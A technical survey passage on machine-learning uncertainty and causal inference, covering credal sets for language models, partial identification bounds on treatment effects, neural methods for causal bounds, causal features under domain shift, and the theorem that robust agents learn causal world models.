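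Most work on credal sets in machine learning concerns single predictions. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) argue that networks should output sets of probabilities because a single distribution can't fully express ignorance. They object that Bayesian averaging removes information about ignorance. This is true of a forecast for one case, but a posterior still distinguishes a fair coin from a trick coin biased in an unknown direction when it forecasts two tosses together. Misspecification is a better argument for sets, because a posterior over theories that are all false can't be relied on for either kind of forecast.

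Their group's random-set networks can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. If a network gives 30% to "cat", 10% to "dog" and 60% to "cat or dog", the probability of "cat" lies between 30% and 90%. A thousand classes have about 10^301 possible groups, so the network uses only a selection. Manchingal and Cuzzolin report that credal and random-set networks are more accurate than Bayesian, ensemble and evidential ones on standard image tests, and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They also say that most such methods provide no coverage guarantee unless engineers add conformal prediction.

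Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply sets of probabilities to language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They train five adapters for each model, using different settings and resamples of the same data. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that the five adapters give it. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers it has not ruled out.

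Suppose three adapters give answer A probabilities of 60%, 55% and 40%, and give answer B probabilities of 25%, 30% and 45%. The average favours A, at 52% against 33%, but the system returns both answers because A's lower probability (40%) is below B's upper probability (45%). When mistakes have a stated penalty, the system can instead apply the earlier abstention rule, using the lower probability in place of the confidence.

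On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On questions from a reading test, it committed 31% to 48% of the time with the original passage, but only 4% to 8% of the time when the researchers replaced the passage with another. The system has no threshold to tune.

Much of this benefit could come from having five adapters rather than from treating them as a set. The table compares the set with an average of the same five adapters, using the model Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy is measured on the 80% of questions each method was most confident about. Detection is how often a method was more uncertain about a question with altered text than about an intact one, and guessing would score 50%. For the average, the table shows the result from the better of two uncertainty scores.

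| Test | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, set | Detection, average | Detection, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| TriviaQA with passage | 92.0% | 91.5% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| TriviaQA without passage | 83.5% | 84.5% | 69.9% | 70.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 99.5% | 99.8% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.0% | 95.3% | 74.2% | 78.3% |

The differences in accuracy were tiny, although on some tests with the other two models the set gained about 8 points. Detection improved on every test with Gemma, but the gain was large only on TriviaQA with the passage. On Qwen2.5-7B, a score based on the average detected altered text better than the set did.

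A set built this way is only as wide as the disagreement among its adapters. Adding adapters can only widen it, and Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five are too few to cover every plausible way to fine-tune a model. The intervals contained the actual accuracy in 24 of 30 groups of questions, and most of the misses were in the groups with the highest confidence. All five adapters share a pretrained model, so they can all reproduce its errors. When they do, the true probability lies outside the set, and the system commits to a wrong answer as readily as the learner with two theories about the coin.

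## Causal models and the bounds that data allow

Somebody had to choose the edges of the credal sets in the previous section. Data and a few stated assumptions can determine the edges instead when the question is about the effect of an action, such as what share of patients would survive if doctors gave everyone a drug. The answer can be very different from the survival rate of the patients who took the drug.

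### A drug and a hidden common cause

A structural causal model has one equation for each observed variable, which gives its value in terms of other variables and unobserved causes. It also has a probability distribution over the unobserved causes. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example with these equations, in words:

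- A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which nobody can observe.
- Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure. No other patients do.
- Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest.
- With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

In this population, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Resistance is a common cause of treatment and survival. It raises the chance of both, so the drug can look helpful even if it isn't.

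An intervention sets a variable from outside. To compute its effect, we replace the variable's equation with a constant and leave the other equations alone. If everyone takes the drug, only the resistant quarter survives, so P(survive | do(drug)) is 25%. If nobody takes it, survival is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. The drug therefore lowers average survival by 15 percentage points, although survival was 42 points higher among those who took it.

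A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to people whose actual outcome we know. To compute it, we keep only the unobserved causes that fit what happened, change the equation for the drug, and recompute the outcome. The doctors in this example were choosing their patients well. Among patients who went without the drug, only 2% of those who died would have survived with it, while 89% of those who survived would have died with it.

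### Same observations, different effects

All these answers follow from the equations, but a learner usually has only data. Questions about a model fall into three levels: what we observe, what happens under interventions, and counterfactuals. In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables and no causal loops, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between the first two levels there are no exceptions, so observations alone never determine all the answers about interventions.

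One of their examples uses two unobserved traits, A and B. Each patient has a 50% chance of having each trait, independently of the other. In one world, trait A determines who gets a treatment and trait B determines who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In another, patients with both traits or neither get the treatment. Everyone with trait A recovers with or without it. The treatment would also cure patients who have only trait B, but they never get it.

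In both worlds, half the patients get the treatment, and the recovery rate is 50% among both treated and untreated patients. No amount of this data can distinguish the worlds. But if doctors treated everyone, 50% would recover in one world and 75% in the other.

An experiment would distinguish these two worlds, though it may not settle counterfactuals. If a trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it, the treatment might make no difference to anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half.

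Using a larger network doesn't avoid the hierarchy theorem. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) define a neural causal model, in which a separate network computes each variable from its direct causes and some random numbers. They prove that, for any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels, and that the hierarchy theorem still applies. A network could represent either of the two worlds above. Both give every possible record the same probability, so they have the same log loss on observational data, and minimizing that loss doesn't favor the correct one.

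### The simplest bound

Observations still rule out some effects. P(x) is the share of people who receive treatment x, and P(x, y) is the share who receive it and have outcome y. We want P(y | do(x)), the share who would have outcome y if everyone received x.

1. For people who did receive x, the intervention changes nothing. They contribute P(x, y).
2. The others make up a share 1 − P(x). We never see their outcome under x, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 1 − P(x).

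Adding the two parts gives

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

If half the people receive a treatment and 70% of those recover, P(x, y) is 0.35, so between 35% and 85% would recover if everyone received it. This range is the identified set, which contains every value compatible with the data and the assumptions. Finding such ranges is called partial identification. According to *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026), the idea that an effect can always be bounded this way goes back to work by Manski (1990) and by Robins and others.

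A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the 0.35 and the 0.5, but the interval would stay 0.5 wide because half the people never received the treatment. As in Young's example, reducing this uncertainty requires a different kind of data.

Here are the bounds for the drug, for an analyst who has records only of who took it and who survived.

| Quantity | Simple bound | True value |
|---|---|---|
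| Survival if everyone takes the drug | 21.5% to 92.5% | 25% |
| Survival if nobody takes it | 22.7% to 51.7% | 40% |
| Difference, in percentage points | −30.2 to +69.8 | −15 |

For any yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the interval for the difference is exactly 100 percentage points wide, because the widths of the two separate intervals equal the untreated and treated shares, which add up to 100%. This interval always includes zero, so without further assumptions, observational data can never show whether a treatment helps on average.

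### How assumptions narrow the interval

Random assignment removes the problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, treated and untreated patients have the same mix of unobserved causes. The survival rate among treated patients then equals the rate if every patient were given the drug, apart from sampling error.

Without an experiment, a causal graph can sometimes do the same job. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and marks pairs that share a hidden cause. In the drug example, resistance affects blood pressure, and the doctors' decisions depend only on blood pressure and chance. Among patients with the same blood pressure status, treatment is therefore as good as random. Suppose the analyst knows this and has blood pressure records. All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.6% of treated patients without it. These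 groups make up 23.75% and 76.25% of the population, so survival under the intervention is

0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6% = 25%,

which is exact, although nobody ever observed resistance. If the doctors had also noticed some other sign of resistance, the calculation would be wrong.

Weaker assumptions leave an interval of possible effects, and Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed in the 1990s how to compute it in some important cases. When treatment and recovery are both yes-or-no, each person belongs to one of four types, however complicated the hidden causes are. They recover either way, never, only with treatment, or only without it. Each type splits into people who got the treatment and people who didn't, which makes eight groups. The data determine four sums of group sizes. For example, the number of treated people who recovered is the number of treated people who recover either way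 plus the number who recover only with treatment.

The largest and smallest effects compatible with these sums can be found by solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently. Bellot (2026) sets out this program in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*. Without further assumptions, the program gives the simple bound, and many assumptions can be added as extra constraints.

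One such assumption is that the treatment never hurts anyone, so nobody would recover only without it. In the example with half the people treated, suppose 40% of the untreated recover. They would also have recovered with treatment, so the lower end rises from 35% to 55%.

The assumption that treatment never hurts is false for this drug. Under it, the bounds on survival if everyone takes the drug become 44.2% and 92.5%, which exclude the true value of 25%. More records of treatment and survival would not reveal the mistake, because a treatment that never hurts could produce any such records.

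An instrument is a variable that affects treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Bellot gives data on a programme that offers places at random, where people may enrol with or without an offer. Apply the simple bound separately to each group:

- With an offer, 28.3% enrolled and had a good outcome, and 33.2% didn't enrol. If everyone enrolled, between 28.3% and 61.5% would have a good outcome.
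- Without an offer, the same calculation gives 11.3% to 73.4%.

The offers were random and affect the outcome only through enrolment, so the true value must be the same in both groups and lie in both intervals, which overlap from 28.3% to 61.5%. Balke and Pearl's method gives the same interval for these data, though for other data it can give one narrower than the overlap.

| Assumptions | Share with a good outcome if everyone enrols |
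|---|---|
| None | 15.4% to 70.5% |
| Random offers that work only through enrolment | 28.3% to 61.5% |
| The same, with a limit on hidden causes | about 33% to 49% |
| Random enrolment | a single value |

The limit in the third row is that hidden causes change the odds of enrolling by at most a factor of three from the observed odds. Anyone who uses that number has to defend it, much as they would the edges of a credal set.

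Data can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. If the intervals for the two groups didn't overlap, no causal model could satisfy the assumptions behind it. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) describes the general form of this test, in which the assumptions fail if no solution of the program fits the observed frequencies. Passing the test doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

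### What a posterior learns about causes

A Bayesian can treat each structural causal model as a theory and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, are each "yes" half the time and agree in 80% of cases. One theory is that X causes Y, and the other is that Y causes X. If someone sets X to "yes", Y will be "yes" 80% of the time under the first theory and 50% under the second.

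Both theories give every observation the same probability, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A learner who starts at 50% for each direction will still be at 50% after a million observations. An experiment can distinguish the theories with few cases. If someone sets X to "yes" in 20 cases and Y is "yes" in 16 of them, the learner's odds become about 47 to 1 in favour of X causing Y.

With unrestricted equations, the two causal directions tie for any pair of variables, because we can always write the joint distribution as P(x) × P(y | x) or as P(y) × P(x | y). If the frequencies are not known in advance, the odds between the directions stay exactly fixed only if the prior over frequencies is the same for both. Otherwise the data can shift the odds, but only because the prior made some frequencies more likely under one direction than the other.

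With more variables, data can exclude some graphs. A posterior over causal graphs gives each arrangement of arrows a probability, which is used to weight its predictions in an average. Without loops or hidden common causes, three variables allow 25 graphs and five allow 29,281. Suppose X affects Z, which affects Y, and each step copies the previous value 90% of the time. The data will rule out a graph in which X and Y are separate causes of Z and are not otherwise connected, because X and Y would then be unrelated, whereas in the data they are correlated.

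But the reversed chain, from Y to Z to X, fits exactly as well, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with a similar example. If we set X to "yes", Y is "yes" 82% of the time in the original chain and 50% in the reversed one. A learner who gives the two chains equal probability will keep forecasting 66%, which is wrong whichever chain is correct.

### A prior over all discrete causal models

Bellot and Dhir use these facts to compute bounds with a Bayesian method. The method requires a prior that doesn't exclude any model compatible with the data.

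For discrete variables, Bellot and Dhir build a "canonical prior" by dividing people into types, as Balke and Pearl did. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a finite number of types can represent any structural causal model with discrete observed variables, whatever its hidden causes. The canonical prior first draws a graph at random, including each possible arrow and each possible hidden common cause with a fixed probability. It then draws the shares of the types from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Bellot and Dhir prove that this prior has full support, meaning it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every such model. Realizability is therefore not an extra assumption when the variables are discrete and the cases are independent draws from one source.

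Computing the posterior for each new dataset would be slow, so they train a network to approximate it:

1. Draw a causal model from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset of between 5 and 5,000 observations from it.
3. Compute the true answers to causal questions about the model, such as P(y | do(x)).
4. Train the network to predict these answers from the dataset. Its output is a probability for each of 50 equal bins between 0 and 1, and the loss is log loss.

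The network learns from simulated causal models, whose true effects are known. Log loss is a proper score, so a flexible enough network that minimizes it outputs the posterior. Training took 3,000 steps, each with 16 simulated datasets. A single pass through the trained network then gives the answer to a question about a new dataset.

### What the network converges to

Bellot and Dhir prove that, as the dataset grows, the output of an ideally trained network converges to the prior restricted to models that produce the observed frequencies. More data determines those frequencies more precisely, but the models that match them all have equal likelihoods and so keep their relative prior probabilities. The resulting distribution covers the identified set, and more data doesn't make it narrower.

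We can compute this limit for the earlier example, where half the people receive treatment and the recovery rates are 70% with it and 40% without. We assume that treatment may affect recovery and that the two share a hidden cause. When the Dirichlet parameter α is 1, all combinations of shares for the eight groups are equally likely, while larger values favour equal shares. The table shows the posterior, given unlimited data, for the share of people who would recover if everyone were treated.

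| | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified set | 35% to 85% | 35% to 85% |
| Middle 95% of the posterior | 40% to 80% | about 52% to 68% |
| Probability that more than 70% would recover | 19% | less than 1% |

Both priors have full support, and both learners have all the information that observation can provide. The learners agree on the ends of the interval, which the data and the assumptions determine, but assign different probabilities within it because their priors differ. A health service that would adopt the treatment only if the recovery rate had at least a 10% chance of exceeding 70% would adopt it under one prior and reject it under the other.

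The example also casts doubt on one of the paper's theorems. Bellot and Dhir state that, in large samples, a 95% credible set from the network (a range to which the posterior gives 95% probability) contains the whole identified set 95% of the time. But their proof concerns ranges that have a 95% posterior probability of containing the entire identified set, not 95% ranges for the effect itself. In the table, the ranges for the effect leave out both ends of the identified set however much data there is, so both learners' ranges would exclude a true recovery rate of 37%.

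They also conclude that the 100% range converges to the identified set. This follows in theory, but a network trained this way will normally give every bin at least a tiny probability, so users have to choose a cut-off.

### Tests with two and three variables

Bellot and Dhir tested the network on two yes-or-no variables, for which exact formulas exist. They compared it with Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that redraws one part of the model at a time while holding the rest fixed. The sampler needs a causal graph, so they ran it on every possible graph and combined the intervals. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

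| Observations | Width, Gibbs | Width, network | Time, Gibbs | Time, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1,053 ms | 4 ms |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1,095 ms | 7 ms |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1,147 ms | 9 ms |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1,322 ms | 15 ms |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1,521 ms | 25 ms |

Both methods had 100% coverage at every sample size, except that the network had 99% with ten observations. Not counting its training, the network was about 250 times faster than the other method with ten observations and 60 times faster with 400. If all the causal questions count equally, the exact intervals have an average width of 0.5, so both methods' intervals were still somewhat wider than the exact ones with 400 observations.

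A second test used a fixed instrumental-variable graph and 95% ranges. With 400 observations, the network's ranges had 98.5% coverage and an average width of 0.47, compared with 100% and 0.60 for Gibbs sampling. The paper doesn't report the average width of the exact intervals in this test. The network's ranges may be narrower because they are more precise or because they leave out the ends of the identified set.

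These problems are tiny, and the number of types grows very quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 2^(2^k) ways, which is 16 for two causes and over four billion for five. Exact methods face the same growth, and for many graphs the calculation is no longer a linear program. Bellot proves which graphs and questions keep it linear when each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes.

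### Searching for the extremes with neural networks

Another approach uses no prior over causal models. Engineers assume a causal graph and train a neural causal model to match the observed data twice, once to minimize the effect and once to maximize it. The two resulting effects estimate the ends of the identified set.

*Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment* (Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, 2024) examines whether this works when variables may be continuous. A trained network matches the data only approximately, which the paper shows can be a serious problem. In its counterexample, the data and the graph determine the effect exactly, but there are other models that match the data arbitrarily closely and whose effects still differ from the true one by more than a fixed amount.

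Their remedy is to limit how steeply each network's output can change with its input, which is called a Lipschitz constraint. They prove that with this constraint, in large samples, the estimated lower bound is no higher than the true effect and no lower than the lowest effect possible under a slightly looser limit on steepness. The guarantee also requires the true mechanisms to obey a known limit, which observational data may not reveal.

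A test of the neural method used two problems with instrumental variables and 5,000 observations each. In the yes-or-no problem, the best possible interval for the average effect was −0.45 to −0.04, which shows that the treatment lowers the outcome. The neural method gave −0.49 to 0.05, which contained the true effect of −0.31 but did not rule out a zero or positive effect. Autobounds, a solver for discrete problems, gave −0.45 to −0.05. In the other problem, most variables were continuous and the true value was 3. The neural method gave 2.49 to 3.24. Autobounds needed the continuous variables split into categories, and gave 1.40 to 3.48.

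Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, improve the accuracy for discrete variables. Their networks minimise

mismatch with the data + λ × effect.

A positive λ pushes the effect down and a negative λ pushes it up. The exact ends correspond to λ approaching zero from either side, but training becomes unreliable there. The researchers train at four small values on each side, from 0.005 to 0.020 in size, fit a straight line to the resulting effects, and extend it to zero. They prove that the relation is approximately linear near zero if the solutions change smoothly with λ. The extended line gives the true ends if training also finds the best solution at each λ.

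In one problem, the true interval was −0.427 to 0.361. The trained networks alone gave about −0.450 to 0.388, and extending the line gave −0.430 to 0.363. The next table shows the average error at the two ends of the interval, over ten simulated datasets for each problem. The 2021 method is an earlier neural approach by Hu and colleagues.

| Problem | Autobounds | 2021 method | Tan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
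|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, two categories | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Instrument, three categories | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Instrument with a proxy variable | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Instrument with an intermediate variable | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The new method was far more accurate than the older neural methods on all four problems. Autobounds was exact on the two simplest and didn't fully converge on the other two. Zhu and colleagues ran all these comparisons on discrete data. The new method can't handle continuous variables, though Tan and colleagues designed theirs to do so. On one dataset with three categories, the new method took 330 seconds, compared with 399 for the 2024 method and 84 for the 2021 method. All three must train new networks for every dataset, while Bellot and Dhir train only once.

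These averages understate how much the direction of an error matters. When Autobounds stops early, its interval is too wide but still valid. A neural search that misses the most extreme model can give an interval that is too narrow and excludes the true effect, and the output won't show the error. The method of Zhu and colleagues also treats the observed frequencies as exact, so its interval doesn't account for sampling error. With a small dataset, the true effect could lie outside the interval even if the search were perfect and the causal graph correct.

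## Causal models and behaviour in new environments

Many researchers expect causal models to help when conditions change. A network that relies on correlations may fail in a new hospital or country, because correlations often depend on local circumstances. They argue that a model of what causes the outcome should be less likely to fail, because causes tend to work the same way everywhere.

### The invariance argument

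The causal parents of an outcome Y are the variables that affect it directly. If a shift changes other variables but leaves the mechanism that produces Y alone, the distribution of Y given all its parents stays the same. More generally, a set of features V is invariant if

P_e(Y | V) = P_f(Y | V) for every pair of environments e and f,

where an environment might be one hospital or one year. The right forecast for given values of V is then the same everywhere.

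*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the benefit in a simulation. An object's shape determines its label, apart from some noise, while its colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in the training data but only 2% of the time in the test data. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, and its accuracy fell from about 99% to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both datasets.

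*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) restates a theorem that also supports the argument. If the noise is additive, no common cause is hidden and shifts can be arbitrarily large, the predictor based on the causal parents has the smallest worst-case squared error. Suppose a linear predictor gives a weight of w to a feature that is not a causal parent. Adding noise with standard deviation t to that feature adds w²t² to the expected squared error. Because t has no limit, only a weight of zero keeps the worst-case error bounded.

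### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the argument on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, such as regions or schools. The researchers trained models in some domains and tested them both there and in a new one.

They used published research to sort the features. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, or that both affect it and are affected by it. For diabetes, education and past smoking were causal, obesity was arguably causal, and high blood pressure was anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects it. Here are the numbers of features for five of the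 tasks.

| Task | What differs between domains | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voted in a presidential election | Region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 |

On all 16 tasks, models using all the features were the most accurate in both the old domains and the new one, to within error bars. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and those using only the causal features came last. When the domain changed, the causal models also generally lost at least as much accuracy as the models using all the features, and significantly more on seven tasks. They lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, and that was because the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

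Accuracy in the new domain ranged from about 60% to 80% on income, but varied by only about one percentage point on diabetes and unemployment, where always predicting the more common outcome does almost as well as any other method. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

Anti-causal features should be especially risky, and models trained on them alone sometimes did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy there on all five tasks that had anti-causal features. Five methods that search for invariant patterns, including invariant risk minimization, never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causal parents from data usually found none.

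Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, so they also tried removing or adding single features, and sampled 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. They trained about 510,000 models in total, including these checks. Smaller sets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether students answer questions correctly. The feature to remove in that task was the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause.

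### When a cause is missing

These results don't contradict the theorem, because its premises probably fail in such data. Four features can't include everything that directly affects a person's income. Zuo and Wang show what happens when a parent is missing. In their example,

Y = A + B + noise and X = A − B + noise,

where A, B and both noise terms are independent with a variance of 1. A is a hidden cause, B is an observed one, and X is a proxy that contains information about A, as a laboratory test does about a hidden illness. The best predictor from B alone is B itself. With the proxy it is (3B + X)/2. The table gives the expected squared error of each if we fit them before any shift.

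| Shift | B only | B and proxy X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 4 added to B | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of A rises by 4 | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 4 added to X | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The causal predictor does better only when the noise added to the proxy has a standard deviation above 1.4. When the hidden cause shifts, the causal predictor does far worse, because it has no information about the change. The mechanism for Y is the same in every row, but the distribution of Y given B alone changes.

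Zuo and Wang therefore choose the features separately for each environment. Extra noise in X raises its variance, which a system can measure before any outcomes arrive, so the system can learn from several training environments when to drop the proxy. This improved predictions in their simulations and two applications, though only slightly for census incomes. The method can't work when a harmless shift and a harmful one change the features in the same way.

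Mechanisms can also change between environments. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. No choice of features protects a predictor if a cause has a different effect in the new environment.

### The worst-case reply

Defenders of causal prediction can answer that its guarantee concerns the worst shift, while ordinary datasets contain mild ones. In the colour example, a classifier that follows colour alone is right as often as the colour agrees with the label. Agreement would have to fall from 98% to below 85% before the shape classifier, which is right 85% of the time, did better.

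Nastl and Hardt tested the reply on artificial data, where they could make shifts as large as they liked. Using all features was still best for most kinds of shift. Causal features did better only when the shift was strong and confined to the anti-causal features. This supports the reply, but only for that kind of shift.

The dispute then depends on which shifts systems will meet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods on seven datasets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes such results to the benchmarks, many of which lack the shifts that would make unreliable correlations harmful. Across a whole test set, models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues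 (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets, sometimes more than half of the new data, where the relation was reversed. Because they searched for such subsets, their results don't show what a typical new environment would look like. Still, the model with the best average would work badly for a hospital whose patients resemble one of these subsets.

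Causal knowledge may be more useful for guiding the construction of new features than for excluding existing ones. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to construct features without discarding the rest. Under artificial shifts designed to leave the mechanisms intact, its accuracy fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. On census data from other states and a later year, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. The paper compares the system with other ways of constructing features, so its results don't conflict with Nastl and Hardt's.

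Learning which features are invariant is also difficult because the training environments may not contain the relevant shifts. In an example from *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), the training environments differ in one variable, while the new environment differs in three. A method that searches for invariance across the training environments selects a predictor whose error in the new environment has no upper bound.

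### What robust behaviour implies

If an agent does cope with every shift, must it have a causal model? Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that it must, in the following setting:

1. The environment is a causal model with finitely many values for each variable. It includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
2. The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the environment, as when it forecasts the weather. Its payoff depends on the decision and the environment.
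3. The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
4. The agent has low regret, meaning that its expected payoff is close to the best possible, under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

For almost all such environments, the agent's decisions under all these shifts are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if the agent has zero regret. When regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

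The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Take the earlier pair of variables X and Y, which are each "yes" half the time and agree in 80% of cases. The agent earns 1 point for guessing Y correctly, without seeing X. Suppose we set X to "yes" with probability r, and otherwise set Y to "no". Write q for the chance that Y is "yes" when we set X to "yes". Y is then "yes" with probability rq, so an optimal agent switches its guess from "no" to "yes" when

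rq = 1/2, which gives q = 1/(2r).

If the agent switches at r = 0.625, q is 80%, so X causes Y. If Y caused X, q would be 50% and the agent would keep guessing "no" up to r = 1. Similar mixtures give the other probabilities.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch slightly too early or late, so a switch at 0.625 shows only that q is between 76% and 84%. With a regret of 0.4, the range would be 48% to 100%, which is too wide to rule out the theory that Y causes X.

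The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Observations alone don't determine which variable causes the other, as the previous section showed. If X causes Y but the agent has learned the reverse, then at r = 0.8 it expects "yes" to be correct 40% of the time, so it guesses "no". "Yes" is actually correct 64% of the time, so the agent averages 0.36 points instead of 0.64. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new domains involves a hidden causal discovery problem, which requires experiments or further assumptions.

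They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under such shifts. This result is the best support for the claim that causal models make systems reliable, but it requires a model that includes all the common causes and a correct description of the shift, and real systems seldom have either.

The theorem doesn't imply that training produces agents with low regret under every shift. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments gives an incentive to learn a causal model, but that an agent can't learn a model that its data don't determine. The fourth premise is also very demanding. An agent that copes with only some shifts may have only part of the model. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose decisions change their environment, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such agents.

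The theorem also doesn't show that anyone could find the causal model by inspecting a network. The agent's policy contains the same information as the model, but extracting it means finding out what the agent would do under many interventions, including ones on hidden variables. Richens and Everitt did this in 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and the reconstructions became less accurate as regret increased. They hope that better procedures could extract readable models from capable systems.

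### Actions mistaken for evidence

When an agent's decisions do affect what it sees next, its past actions become part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) shows that a sequence model, such as a language model, can then draw false conclusions from those actions.

Suppose there are two slot machines, one that pays out on 60% of plays and one that pays out on 20%. An expert knows which is which and always plays the better one. A sequence model learns from records of the expert's plays, which don't include what the expert knew, and then has to play by itself.

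On its first turn, the model assigns 50% probability each to "left" and "right", and draws "left" at random. In every record, the player played the generous machine. If the model treats its own choice like any other entry in a record, it assigns 100% probability to the left machine being generous and keeps playing left however often it loses.

In Bayes' rule, the error is one extra factor. For an action taken by the expert, the right calculation is

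P(theory | action, result) ∝ P(theory) × P(action | theory) × P(result | theory, action).

The model chose its own action at random, regardless of which machine was generous. The action is an intervention, so the middle factor must be removed. The table shows the resulting probability that the left machine is generous.

| What has happened | Own action as evidence | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
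| Chose left, no result yet | 100% | 50% |
| One win | 100% | 75% |
| One loss | 100% | 33% |
| Two losses | 100% | 20% |

The first model wins 40% of its plays on average, because half the time it keeps playing the worse machine. The second can learn from its results and win close to 60%.

The error occurs only when a hidden common cause, here the expert's knowledge, influenced both the recorded actions and the results. If the records had included a label on each machine, the expert's choice would have added no information beyond the label, and conditioning on actions would have done no harm. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect many practical uses to be largely unaffected. The problem does arise with the experts on the frozen lake, who knew where the unsafe ice was.

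Dropping the factor requires knowing which entries are the model's own actions and how they relate to the rest. Engineers can also build this distinction into training by letting the learner choose the machine and using what the expert would have played at that point as the training target. The recorded choices then carry no information about the machines, so the model has to learn from wins and losses.

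### Bounds on performance elsewhere

A causal model that doesn't determine how a system will perform in a new environment may still put limits on that performance. Transportability theory studies which results carry over from one environment to another, given a causal graph that marks the mechanisms that may differ. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the theory to cases where the answer is a range. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value of some average in the new environment, over all causal models that fit the graph and the data from the old environments. If the average is a classifier's error, the upper end is its worst-case error.

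We can work this out for shapes and colours if we assume that only the mechanism for colour may differ. Suppose the shape is clear in 70% of cases and gives the right label in 95% of those. In the other 30%, the shape is unclear and gives the right label about 62% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 85% | 85% |
| Colour only | 98% | 0% to 100% |
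| Shape when clear, colour otherwise | 96% | 66.5% to 96.5% |

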